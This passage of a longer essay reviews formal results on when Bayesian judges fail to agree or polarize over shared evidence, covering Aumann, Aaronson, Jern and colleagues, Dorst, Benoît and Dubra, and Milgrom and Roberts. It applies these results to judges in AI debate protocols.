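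### Judges who are unsure what the evidence means

Judges can also fail to agree when they rule out nothing. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, consider judges who see the same endless series of signals but are slightly unsure how the signals relate to the claim. The judges come to agree about how often each signal appears. They may still disagree about the claim, because the same frequency can arise whether it is true or false. In the limit, a judge's odds are:

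limiting odds = prior odds × f(ρ if the claim is true) / f(ρ if the claim is false)

Here ρ is the long-run share of signals that favour the claim, and f is the judge's prior probability density for ρ.

In their main example, with numbers filled in, Ruth initially gives the flaw a probability of 1/3 and Omar gives it 2/3. Ruth is nearly certain that a test gives the right answer between 79% and 81% of the time, and Omar is nearly certain that it does so between 74% and 76% of the time. Each leaves a very small probability that the results are uninformative. If 80% of the results indicate a flaw, Ruth becomes almost certain that the flaw exists. Omar expected about 75% or about 25%, so he decides that the test is uninformative and returns to 2/3. If 75% of the results indicate a flaw, Omar becomes almost certain that it exists and Ruth returns to 1/3. Whatever share of the results indicates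 a flaw, at least one of them dismisses the evidence, and their probabilities remain at least a third apart.

Each judge expects to learn the truth and expects the other to fail. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the gap can persist even as the judges' doubts about the signals shrink towards zero. This depends on how quickly a judge's probabilities fall as frequencies get further from the one she expects. In a standard family of examples, agreement survives a little uncertainty if these probabilities fall exponentially, as in a normal distribution, but can break down if they fall more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution.

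Acemoglu and colleagues give a plausible example of someone dismissing evidence because there is too much of it. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with five papers in it looks better than one with three, but a candidate with 2,000 would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. A debater who presents too many favourable results could similarly make a judge doubt that their source is reliable.

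When judges have very little uncertainty about the signals, their beliefs also provably stay close for a long period before drifting apart. A debate will usually end before that drift begins, and it may end before their beliefs have become close.

### Judges who compare their probabilities

Judges who talk to each other can learn from each other's opinions as well as from the transcript. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know the posteriors, each knows that the other knows them, each knows that the other knows this, and so on. In symbols, where I₁ and I₂ are the two people's information:

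if it is common knowledge that P(A | I₁) = q₁ and P(A | I₂) = q₂, then q₁ = q₂

Aumann uses an example to show that ordinary knowledge of each other's probabilities isn't enough to guarantee agreement. There are four equally probable states, and the claim is true in states 1 and 4. Ruth can tell only whether the state is in the pair 1–2 or the pair 3–4. Omar can tell only whether it is state 4. The actual state is 1, so Ruth gives the claim a probability of 1/2 and Omar gives it 1/3, even though each can work out the other's probability.

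They would agree if they spoke. When Omar announces 1/3, Ruth learns nothing new, but state 4 is now publicly ruled out. If the state were 3, Ruth would now announce 0. She announces 1/2 instead, so Omar rules out state 3 and moves to 1/2 as well.

The proof takes the smallest set of states that is common knowledge. This set is made up of whole groups of states that Ruth can't tell apart. She gives the claim probability q₁ in each group, so the claim's probability across the whole set is q₁. The set is also made up of whole groups of states that Omar can't tell apart, and he gives the claim probability q₂ in each, so the claim's probability across the whole set is also q₂, and q₁ must equal q₂.

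Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two judges who share a prior, and who each have finitely many possible pieces of information, will agree after a finite number of steps if they take turns announcing their probabilities and revising them. But for any number n, there is a case in which they repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n. A developer who watched them for a few rounds might wrongly conclude that they were being stubborn. *Rational Dialogues* (2023), by the same two economists, argues that any finite conversation is rational in some context.

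Judges who agree in this way may also leave information unused. Suppose Ruth and Omar each see a different fair coin toss, and the claim is that the two results match. Both say 50% and have no reason to revise, although they would know the answer if they told each other what they saw. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases have probability zero under their random model.

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two judges with a common prior who exchange messages will come within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is about 1,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor, though many conversations will be shorter. The bound does not depend on how much the judges know, and each message can be as short as two bits.

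Aaronson also points out that these judges are very unlike ordinary people. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks the chance is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average.

### Whether Ruth and Omar share a prior

These results may apply to Ruth and Omar even though they start with different priors, because their opinions came from experience. Ruth has seen false alarms, and Omar has seen programs fail. According to Aumann, the economist John Harsanyi argued that all differences in people's probabilities should come from differences in information. Aaronson's version of the argument is that two people had the same prior before whatever first made their priors differ. If so, Ruth's and Omar's priors partly reflect evidence that the debate transcript leaves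 out.

Suppose both started at 50% before they had any experience of such programs, and that their experiences are independent evidence about this one. The likelihood ratio is then 1/9 for Ruth's experience and 3/2 for Omar's. Multiplying these by the debate's ratio of 4 gives odds of 2/3, or a probability of 40%, so both would rule that there is no flaw. If they had both started at 20%, the same two opinions would imply likelihood ratios of 4/9 and 6. The combined probability would then be 73%, and both would rule that there is a flaw.

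Ruth and Omar therefore need to know what prior they once shared, as well as each other's current probabilities. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) identifies four unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof, one of which is that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share. Two strangers on a panel of judges are unlikely to have this knowledge.

### Agreement without a common prior

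More recent work replaces the common prior with a condition that a person or a machine could meet in practice. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor and a predictive model that have different information about each patient. They take turns giving a probability until their probabilities are close, and then both learn the outcome. They repeat the process with another patient the next day.

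The doctor and the model need only be calibrated with respect to each other's answers. Across all the times the model gives a particular number and the doctor replies "70%", the event must happen 70% of the time, and the same must hold for the model's replies to the doctor. Over enough days, their predictions then come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of days, after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds each day. If they only have to agree on what to do, to within a loss of ε, the limit is 1/(εδ), which is 100 rounds instead of 1,000 when ε and δ are both 0.1. On the days when they agree, their final predictions are also more accurate on average than either party's first ones. Aaronson's theorem doesn't guarantee this gain in accuracy, because it concerns only whether the judges agree.

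Judges can learn that their priors are wrong from feedback about outcomes. If Ruth gives each of hundreds of programs a 10% probability of having a flaw, and 40% of them turn out to have one, she can see that her prior is too low for programs of this kind.

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, requires neither the common prior nor the feedback. The judges exchange messages until some common prior fits their current beliefs, adopt it, and then continue as in Aaronson's protocol. Two judges considering one question need at most on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states of the world. Twenty yes-or-no facts give about a million states. Nayebi proves that, for one broad class of protocols, some cases require communication proportional to D times the distance between the priors. Each judge must also reason from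 a prior other than her own, which Bayes' rule alone would not lead her to do.

### Conditions that a debate protocol could supply

A standard debate meets few of the conditions in these theorems, but a developer could supply some of them.

| Condition | In a standard debate | What a developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence continues until it settles the question | The transcript ends after a few rounds | Allow more rounds when a judge starts far from 50% |
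| Neither judge rules out what the other thinks possible | Nobody checks | Ask for priors and query any zeros, though no list can cover every event |
| Judges agree about what the evidence means | Each judge uses her own auxiliary beliefs | Let debaters argue about a source's reliability as a separate question |
| Judges share a prior and know it | Each judge brings her own | Assign a prior, or use copies of one model |
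| Judges hear each other's probabilities | Each judge works alone | Share the numbers and allow revisions |
| Judges learn the correct answer | Not on questions that nobody can check | Give judges practice on questions with known answers |

The debaters also choose the evidence, which can make judges disagree about its strength even when they agree on how reliable each test is. Suppose a test has a 60% chance of raising an alarm if the program has a flaw and a 20% chance if it does not, so one alarm has a likelihood ratio of 3. A debater presents three alarms. Ruth believes the debater ran only three tests, so for her the likelihood ratio is 27. Omar believes the debater ran twenty and picked three alarms to show. Twenty tests on a program without the flaw will produce at least three alarms 79% of the time, so for him the ratio is only about 1.3.

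More alarms chosen in the same way would not settle this disagreement. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen, 2025) shows that Bayesians who are uncertain about the bias in public signals, and disagree about it, can keep disagreeing no matter how many signals they receive. The opposing debater could help by presenting the other seventeen results, if it has them. Recording every test in a log that both debaters and both judges can read would be more reliable.

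Judges can easily share their probabilities, but the effect depends on how real judges respond to one another, which is a separate question about panels. Using copies of one language model as judges is an easy way to give them all the same prior, but they would then agree on a wrong answer as readily as on a right one.

Practice with known answers is more promising because it could make the judges more accurate as well as bring them closer together. A developer could have Ruth and Omar judge several hundred programs whose flaws are known, and show them the correct answer each time. This would help them judge new programs of the same kind but, as with the tests that Buhl and colleagues suggest, the benefit may not carry over to questions that nobody can check.

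## How the same evidence can move two Bayesian judges in opposite directions

Evidence can also push two judges further apart, making one more confident of a claim and the other less. Different priors alone can't cause this. For a yes-or-no claim, the direction a judge moves depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises her probability for the claim and a ratio below 1 lowers it, whatever her prior, unless she was already certain. Judges who agree on both likelihoods have the same ratio, so they move in the same direction, as Ruth and Omar did.

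Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that the same argument also rules out two judges moving toward each other. If a believer and a sceptic share the likelihoods, the evidence cannot make the believer less sure of the claim and the sceptic more sure. Psychologists had generally treated polarization as irrational and moving toward each other as sometimes reasonable, but both require the judges to disagree about whether the evidence supports the claim.

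### A regulator that only one judge trusts

A regulator reports that a product is safe, and two judges must decide whether it is. The regulator may be honest, or it may be captured, meaning that it serves the company it ought to supervise. The judges agree on how probable such a report is in each case:

| | Product is safe | Product is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Honest regulator | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Captured regulator | 0.5 | 0.9 |

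The second row makes sense if a company with a dangerous product presses hard for a public clearance, while a company with a safe product often doesn't seek one.

Judge A thinks the regulator is honest with probability 0.9, and judge B with probability 0.2. Neither thinks that the regulator's honesty depends on whether this product is safe. For judge A:

P(report | safe) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77

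P(report | unsafe) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27

likelihood ratio = 0.77 / 0.27 = 2.85

For judge B:

P(report | safe) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56

P(report | unsafe) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.76

likelihood ratio = 0.56 / 0.76 = 0.74

If judge A starts with a 0.60 probability that the product is safe, her odds rise from 1.5 to 4.28, a probability of 0.81. If judge B starts at 0.40, his odds fall from 0.67 to 0.49, a probability of 0.33. The gap between their probabilities grows from 20 percentage points to 48, even though both have applied Bayes' rule correctly.

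Even if both judges had started at 50%, they would have reached opposite verdicts, because the report would have taken judge A to 74% and judge B to 42%. The report is evidence of safety for a judge who thinks the regulator is more than 40% likely to be honest, and evidence of danger for a judge who thinks honesty is less likely than that.

The report also lowers both judges' probability that the regulator is honest, from 90% to 88% for judge A and from 20% to 13% for judge B, because each thinks a captured regulator was more likely than an honest one to issue it. So the judges move in the same direction on honesty even though they move in opposite directions on safety.

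### Which causal models permit polarization

Jern and colleagues, who are psychologists, worked out the general conditions under which the same evidence can move two Bayesian judges in opposite directions. In one of their examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is better.

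Jern and colleagues represent the causal model of such a situation as a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly influences, together with the probabilities that go with the arrows. They assume that two judges agree on everything in the network except their priors for the things that have no arrows leading into them. In the regulator example, those are the product's safety and the regulator's honesty.

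The examples in this table are illustrations of the main kinds of network they considered:

| What the auxiliary factor influences | Example | Can the judges polarize? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | A maker's budget affects a product's safety, and only safety affects the test result | No |
| The evidence, as a step between it and the claim | Safety affects the number of injuries, and only injuries affect the report | No |
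| The evidence, separately from the claim | A regulator's honesty affects its report | Yes |
| Both the claim and the evidence, which the claim also affects | A careless company makes worse products and also puts pressure on the regulator | Yes |
| Both the claim and the evidence, with no arrow between them | The size of an effect determines both whether people call it "effective" and what studies find | Yes, if the factor has more than two values |

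The judges cannot polarize if every path in the network from the things they disagree about to the evidence passes through the claim. They then agree on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false, so they must move in the same direction. Jern and colleagues conjecture that every other network can produce polarization for some choice of probabilities, except those in which the evidence carries no information about the claim.

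To test whether polarization requires unusual probabilities, they assigned random probabilities to the permissive networks, 20,000 times for each setting. The judges moved apart in 5% to 12% of trials. These figures show only that polarization does not require finely tuned probabilities, because random networks are not a sample of the questions people argue about.

### Another reading of the classic experiments

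In several experiments, believers and sceptics read the same material and their opinions moved further apart. The most famous is a 1979 study of opinions on the death penalty by Lord, Ross and Lepper, who gave people one study that found a deterrent effect and one that did not. Jern and colleagues constructed Bayesian networks in which people with reasonable auxiliary beliefs would also have moved further apart.

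In one of these networks, a supporter believes that the death penalty deters murder but that most experts disagree. She also thinks researchers' expectations affect their results, so that studies find the truth 90% of the time if the experts are right and do no better than coin tosses if they are wrong. She then reads two conflicting studies. If the death penalty did not deter murder, the experts would probably be right and both studies would probably find no deterrent effect. If it does, the experts are probably wrong and she would expect conflicting results. The mixed evidence therefore supports her view. An opponent who also thinks most experts disagree with him can reason the same way to the opposite conclusion.

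Working through the probabilities that Jern and colleagues chose for three of their networks gives these results:

| Topic | Auxiliary belief | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | Whether experts think it works | 80% to 88% | 20% to 12% |
| Death penalty | How large the effect is, on a four-point scale | 80% to 85% | 20% to 15% |
| Whether Jesus is the son of God, after a story about a church cover-up | Whether true believers should expect challenges to their faith | 82% to 87% | 18% to 14% |

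The changes are modest, and the auxiliary beliefs are guesses, since the original experimenters did not ask about them. Jern and colleagues say only that the experiments cannot rule out such explanations.

Their second network for the death penalty bears on biased assimilation. Lord, Ross and Lepper accepted that people can reasonably rate a study as weaker because it contradicts what they already believe, but objected when people then used those ratings to strengthen the same belief. In the network, however, both steps follow from Bayes' rule. A supporter who expects a very large effect treats the study that found a very small one as probably a fluke, which leaves her with the other study, which supports her view. She would be wrong to discard the unwelcome study altogether, since it still has a small chance of being right.

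Jern and colleagues also tested 417 people on an invented medical case to control their auxiliary beliefs. Participants saw how common four diseases were and then read two conflicting test results for one patient. When the frequencies made one result look like a fluke, Bayes' rule required participants to become more certain of their first diagnosis. Among those who had first chosen which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% did so, compared with 22% in a control group. Among those who did not make this choice first, the most common response was to become less certain, contrary to the rule. Auxiliary beliefs influenced how people revised their diagnoses, but many did not follow Bayes' rule.

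### Why whole groups move apart

The regulator example doesn't explain why the judge who already thought the product was safe was also the one who trusted the regulator. If we swap their levels of trust, judge A falls from 60% to 53% and judge B rises from 40% to 66%, so B ends up more confident than A that the product is safe. In a population where trust in the regulator was unrelated to opinions of the product, some pairs of judges would move apart and others would move closer together. The shifts in the experiments were more systematic, with believers as a group moving one way and sceptics the other.

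Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, offer an explanation that does not require biased reasoning. People's earlier opinions may come from earlier evidence of the same kind. Let both judges start at 50% on the product's safety, with their original levels of trust, and read two independent reports from the same regulator, each saying that the product is safe:

| Reports read | Judge A | Judge B |
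|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 74% | 42% |
| 2 | 84% | 33% |

Each judge's level of trust produced both their opinion after the first report and their response to the second. Someone who met the judges after the first report would see a believer and a sceptic, and after the second would wrongly think they had bent the evidence to fit their opinions.

The economists Benoît and Dubra call evidence equivocal if it supports the claim in one state of the auxiliary matter and counts against it in the other, as the regulator's report does. They prove that new evidence will completely split a population of experts who have all seen the same earlier evidence if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar to the old. In a complete split, everyone above some level of belief moves up and everyone below it moves down. Evidence of an unfamiliar kind may still move pairs of experts apart,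 but not in a pattern that follows their earlier opinions. A debater who cites another study of the usual kind to a panel of specialists may therefore divide them more sharply than one who finds a new kind of evidence.

Two judges can also polarize over evidence that is not equivocal. In Benoît and Dubra's example, the auxiliary question is whether places adopt the death penalty because murder is rising or for unrelated political reasons. Murder then rises in two places that adopted the death penalty. This counts against deterrence on either assumption, but it also suggests that murder was already rising. If a judge's earlier evidence led her to associate an existing rise in murder with a working deterrent, she may end up slightly more convinced that the death penalty deters murder. Her confidence rises from 50.1% to 50.2%, while another judge's falls from 47.9% to 47.7%. The effect is tiny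 here, and Benoît and Dubra show that it cannot polarize a whole population.

In their model everyone eventually agrees, as in the theorems on merging opinions, but mixed evidence can keep dividing people with strong views until then. Agreement can take a long time. If the product is safe and the regulator honest, about 80% of its reports will say "safe", compared with 90% if the product is unsafe and the regulator captured. Judge B, who starts out 50% confident that the product is safe and has 20% trust in the regulator, would need about 30 independent reports just to get back to 50%.

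### Factions

Sometimes no number of reports can distinguish between two possibilities. *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs* (Freeborn, 2024) gives the example of a barometer that may be reliable or systematically wrong. A low reading is equally probable whether the pressure is low and the barometer is reliable, or the pressure is not low and the barometer always indicates the opposite of the truth.

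Freeborn simulated 40 people who started with random opinions about the pressure and the barometer, then gave them all the same 20 pieces of evidence about the barometer's reading. They formed two groups. One believed that the pressure was low and the barometer reliable, and the other rejected both claims. A person's opinion of the barometer had become a good predictor of their opinion of the pressure, a pattern Freeborn calls factionalization.

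He then gave people reasons for their opinion of the barometer. It might be an aneroid barometer, and aneroid barometers might or might not be reliable. Sixty simulated people came to disagree about these underlying beliefs too, splitting into four groups, although the evidence was still only about the reading.

Freeborn also proves that a Bayesian who knows that everyone shares her network should not expect their complete sets of beliefs, including how the beliefs fit together, to drift further apart after they all learn the same thing. If their opinions on individual questions do spread out, she should expect those opinions to become more correlated. This holds on average, and a surprising piece of evidence can still produce the opposite result.

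Disagreement can also cause distrust. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, simulated scientists who share their results but give less weight to results from colleagues whose beliefs differ from their own. The groups could split permanently into opposing camps, and their beliefs were usually less accurate overall. O'Connor and Weatherall call this habit justifiable, since scientists have to judge each other's reliability somehow, but they do not claim it is rational for each individual.

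### What Bayes' rule allows and what it rules out

In *Bayesian Polarization*, Danenberg (2026) asks how far judges can polarize when they agree on how likely the evidence is under every complete description of the world. Danenberg credits the economists Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff with a known limit for questions whose possible answers form a scale. If the probability of the evidence depends only on the answer to such a question, one judge cannot shift towards the low end across the whole scale while another shifts towards the high end.

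The four-point death penalty network is consistent with this limit. The death penalty supporter in it becomes more confident that the effect is in the upper half of the scale, but her probability that it is at the very bottom also rises, from 10% to 13%. Her belief therefore moves up at one cut-off and down at another. A yes-or-no question about whether the death penalty "works" records only the first change.

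With more than one question, judges can move apart on all of them. In Danenberg's main example, there are two questions, whether the best economic policy is liberal or conservative and whether the best immigration policy is. The first judge has these priors:

| | Immigration: liberal | Immigration: conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Economy: liberal | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Economy: conservative | 1/4 | 1/8 |

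The second judge's priors are the mirror image, with 3/8 on conservative answers to both questions. Both judges then learn that the two best policies are on the same side, but not which side. The first judge's probability of a liberal answer rises from 62.5% to 75% on each question, and the second judge's falls from 37.5% to 25%. Each judge's belief about one question served as the auxiliary belief for the other. Further evidence of this kind wouldn't change either judge's probabilities, because it can't distinguish between the two remaining possibilities.

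Danenberg proves that with two questions that each have two possible answers, public evidence can permanently polarize judges on both questions only if it shows that the answers go together without showing what they are. Longer scales allow more kinds of evidence, but the evidence must still leave both ends of each scale possible. It also must not point towards high answers on both questions or low answers on both, or systematically pair high answers on one with low answers on the other.

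There are stricter definitions of polarization, and Bayes' rule rules some of them out:

| Where the judges move in opposite directions | After one piece of evidence | After endless evidence of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| On each question taken separately | Possible | Possible |
| Also on whether all the answers are above given levels | Possible | Impossible |
| On every event that higher answers can only make more likely | Impossible | Impossible |

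In the policy example, the judges move in opposite directions on each question, yet both become more confident that conservative policies are best on both questions. The first judge goes from 12.5% to 25% and the second from 37.5% to 75%.

A developer could use these limits as a test. If two judges moved in opposite directions on every question and every combination of questions, they could not both be applying Bayes' rule with the same likelihoods. One of them might have made a mistake, or they might disagree about something the developer had not asked about.

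### Closer attention to unwelcome evidence

Judges who receive the same transcript may not read it with equal care. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) shows that two rational people can polarize because attention takes effort. They must guess which of two answers, A or B, is correct, and a correct guess earns a payoff of 1. One person thinks A is 70% likely to be correct, and the other thinks it is 30% likely. Both see a clue that is right 60% of the time. Each can also study a second clue that is right 80% of the time, but doing so lowers their payoff by 0.1.

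The free clue favours A and raises the first person's confidence in A to 78% and the second's to 39%. The second clue is now worth only about 0.02 to the first person, because it is unlikely to improve her guess, so she stops with more confidence in A than she started with. It is worth about 0.19 to the second person, who pays for it, finds that it favours B, and drops to 14%, which is below that person's starting point.

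If the first person had also studied the second clue, she would have dropped to 47%, and both would have guessed B. They reached opposite verdicts only because she chose to stop reading. Debate judges face a similar choice when transcripts are long, or when a scoring rule like the one Michael and colleagues used penalizes them for each extra round. A simple remedy for this kind of polarization is to pay judges to finish the transcript and check that they have.

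The philosopher Thomas Kelly made a related argument in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). People tend to look harder for flaws in studies they dislike, so they find more. Kelly argued that someone who has found a real flaw, or a plausible alternative explanation, has learned something relevant and can reasonably give the study less weight. Two people who read the same studies but examined different ones closely no longer have the same evidence.

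This defence is weaker for a judge who knows about her habit. If she has checked only the arguments against her view, she should suspect that the arguments for it also contain flaws she would have found by checking. In a debate, the opponent has an incentive to point those flaws out, so a judge who reads both sides in full should depend less on her choice of what to check.

### One right response or several

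Judges A and B respond correctly to the report, given their trust in the regulator. Whether they were entitled to such different levels of trust depends partly on whether a body of evidence supports exactly one opinion, which philosophers dispute. Roger White argued in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) that it does. If the same evidence allowed a person either to believe or to disbelieve a claim, he reasoned, weighing the evidence would be no better a way to choose than taking a pill that produced one of the two beliefs at random.

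Miriam Schoenfield replied in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people can reasonably have different standards for weighing evidence. A person thinks her own standards are a good guide to the truth, so the conclusion she reaches by following them does not look random to her, even if she accepts that someone with other standards could reasonably disagree. The dispute is over whether she needs a reason to prefer her standards that does not depend on them.

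Suppose judge A has worked with honest regulators and judge B with corrupt ones. White can then call both rational because their total evidence differs, and their views should move closer together if they share their experiences. If they have had the same experiences, White would call at least one of them unreasonable, while Schoenfield could still call both rational. The developer receives opposite verdicts in either case. It can ask judges with different experiences to explain them to each other, but judges who differ only in their standards may have nothing left to share.

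### Predicting one's own change of mind

There is a further limit on what a Bayesian can expect of herself. The average of the probabilities she might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, must equal the probability she has now. In the regulator example, there are two possible reports:

| Report | Chance, according to A | A's new probability of "safe" | Chance, according to B | B's new probability of "safe" |
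|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 57% | 81% | 68% | 33% |
| "Unsafe" | 43% | 32% | 32% | 55% |
| Average | | 60% | | 40% |

Averaged over the possible reports, each judge's confidence matches her starting point. A report of "unsafe" would have made the judges change sides instead of moving apart, so neither could have known beforehand which way the report would move her. A judge who knew that the next speech would make her more confident should already be more confident.

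The rule does not prevent her from predicting how other people's probabilities will change. Judge B thinks a "safe" report is likely and knows that judge A would trust it, so he expects A's probability to rise from 60% to 65% on average.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks this rule is a serious problem for the models described so far. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, he argues that people can often predict how their own opinions will change. Someone who moves to a town where nearly everyone holds one political view can guess which way she will drift. He writes in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that standard Bayesian assumptions make such predictable polarization irrational, whatever people's evidential standards, background beliefs or levels of trust. So the networks of Jern and colleagues can explain why two people moved apart, but not how a rational person could have predicted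 her own shift.

Dorst's solution is to allow ambiguous evidence, which leaves a rational person unsure how confident she ought to be. In one of his examples, a fair coin decides whether a row of letters and gaps can be completed to make an English word, and someone looks for the word. If she finds one, she knows the row can be completed. If she doesn't, it is hard to tell how strongly that suggests there is no word, because she may have missed something she should have noticed.

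We can fill in some numbers. Suppose she finds the word in half of the cases where there is one. A standard Bayesian would then give 100% when she finds a word and 33% when she does not, for an average of 50%. Now suppose that a word she missed still leaves a faint hint in the letters, so that the right response is 50% if there is a word and 33% if there isn't, and she can't be certain which response is right. Her average is then:

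1/4 × 100% + 1/4 × 50% + 1/2 × 33% = 54%

She can expect searching to make her more confident that there is a word, even though it also makes her more accurate on average. Dorst proves that a series of such steps can predictably polarize people even if each step, taken alone, should make them more accurate.

*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, defends the standard rule, which its author calls the conservation of expected evidence. A Bayesian would naturally object that if the faint hint in the word puzzle affects the searcher at all, it is part of her evidence and she should take it into account, which brings the average back to 50%. If it does not affect her, 33% is the right response whether or not there is a word. Dorst has to maintain that a person can respond rationally to evidence without being able to tell exactly what it supports. People are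 often in that position, but it is less clear that an ideal reasoner could be.

Looking for a flaw in a debater's argument is a lot like looking for a hidden word. A judge who finds a flaw knows the argument has one, but if she finds none, she can't be sure whether the argument is sound or she missed something. If Dorst is right, a judge who looks for flaws only in the arguments against her own view could become more confident in that view without being irrational, and could even predict that she would. On the standard view, she has failed to correct for a one-sided search. Either way, the remedy is to search both sides' arguments.

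### Arguing about the regulator

Benoît and Dubra suggest that people who want to reduce a disagreement should often give information about the auxiliary matter instead of more direct evidence. In the regulator example, judge A is at 81% and judge B at 33% after the first report. The debater arguing that the product is safe could then present a second report from the same regulator, or show that the regulator once condemned a product that really was unsafe. An honest regulator would have condemned that product with probability 0.8 and a captured one with probability 0.1, so the past case has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of honesty.

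| Added to the first report | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 81% | 33% |
| A second, independent report that this product is safe | 89% | 25% |
| One past case in which the regulator condemned an unsafe product | 85% | 52% |
| Two such cases | 86% | 68% |
| One past case in which the regulator cleared an unsafe product | 71% | 28% |

The second report pushes the judges further apart, but a single past case is enough for both to rule that the product is safe. Evidence about the regulator's past moves both judges in the same direction because they agree about what it means. The opposing debater can use the same method, as the last row shows.

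To choose such evidence, a debater has to know which auxiliary belief divides the judges. Judges could say before the debate how much they trust each main source, or explain their provisional verdicts between rounds. A developer with many past verdicts could also try to infer the auxiliary beliefs from them. *Rational Irrationality* did something similar by fitting Bayesian networks to experimental data on opinions about climate change, to identify what contributes to polarization.

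The approach fails if the judges also disagree about the evidence on the auxiliary question. Judge B might suspect that the condemned product came from a rival of the company, and that a captured regulator would gladly condemn a rival's product. If he thinks a captured regulator would have done so with probability 0.8, the past case has a likelihood ratio of 1 and he stays at 33%. The disagreement has moved from the regulator's honesty to its motives in the earlier case, much as Freeborn's simulated people ended up divided over types of barometer.

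The debater can go down another level and show who made the condemned product. That may be a matter of public record, which would make it a leaf question that both judges answer the same way. If the company itself made the product, judge B's explanation fails and the past case regains most of its weight as evidence. But if judge B thinks the same company controls the public record and every other source the debater could cite, the debate can keep descending without reaching anything both judges accept. Each level also takes at least one round, so the debate may end before it reaches a question that both judges answer the same way.

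## Economic models of debaters who know what the judge believes

In most of the examples so far, no one chose the evidence to persuade the judges, who differed only over how to interpret it. In a real debate, a debater picks evidence to win, and one that trains long enough against the same judge will learn what she already believes. Economists have studied this kind of choice by lobbyists, salespeople and trial lawyers since the 1980s.

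### Rivals who can withhold evidence but not invent it

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. The parties in its model can prove what they know, so they can withhold information but cannot lie.

Suppose a vendor holds a certified security score for its program, from 0 to 10, and may show it to the judge or withhold it. A sceptical judge can get the score without a rival's help by treating silence as a score of 0, because a vendor with a higher score then does better by showing it. This works only if she knows that the vendor has a score and wants to look safe. If she thinks the vendor may never have run the test, a vendor with a low score can stay silent and pass for one that has no score.

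A rival can make up for a judge's lack of scepticism. A credulous judge might assume a score of 5 unless someone shows her otherwise. The vendor will then reveal any score above 5, and a rival who also has the score will reveal any score below 5. If another judge assumes 8, the vendor will reveal any score above 8 and the rival any score below 8, so both judges learn the true score.

Milgrom and Roberts conclude that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the issue and what the parties want. If she is not, competition is generally not enough, but when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce how much she needs to know and how sophisticated she needs to be.

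AI debate meets several of these conditions. The protocol gives the debaters opposite goals, and the judge knows them. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, software marked genuine quotations, so debaters could not pass off invented ones. It is harder to ensure that the rival has the same evidence and enough room to present it. Even then, two judges who both see a score of 7 may disagree about whether a program with that score is safe.

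### Room for only part of the evidence

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked which rules of debate work best when the listener can take in only two arguments. In their model, five independent and equally important facts each favour one of two debaters, and the debater with at least three facts deserves to win. Both debaters know all five facts, but each can cite only facts in its own favour. Glazer and Rubinstein looked for the rules that give the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of facts.

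| Format | Fewest wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|
| One debater cites two facts | 4 |
| Both debaters cite one fact at the same time | 5 |
| One debater cites a fact and the other replies with one | 3 |

If a listener took the third format at face value, she would hear one fact on each side in 30 of the 32 cases and would have to guess, so she would be wrong about 15 times. The best rule does better by making the strength of a reply depend on what it answers:

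| First debater cites | Second debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Fact 1 | Fact 2 |
| Fact 2 | Fact 3 or 5 |
| Fact 3 | Fact 4 |
| Fact 4 | Fact 2 or 5 |
| Fact 5 | Fact 1 or 4 |

If the first debater cites fact 1 and the second replies with fact 3, the listener infers that fact 2 also favours the first debater, since the second debater would otherwise have cited it. She then gives the first debater a 75% chance of deserving to win. If the reply is fact 2 instead, she puts that chance at 20%.

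People seem to reason in a similar way. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to rebut evidence that education had got worse in Bangkok by citing one city where it had improved. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although nothing in the question made Manila more relevant. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of a second group of 62 students chose Brussels.

The 75% figure depends on the listener's prior that each fact is equally likely to favour either side. If she thought each fact had only a 20% chance of favouring the first debater, the same exchange would leave that debater with a 36% chance, and she would rule the other way. Two judges could also disagree because only one of them infers something from the missing reply.

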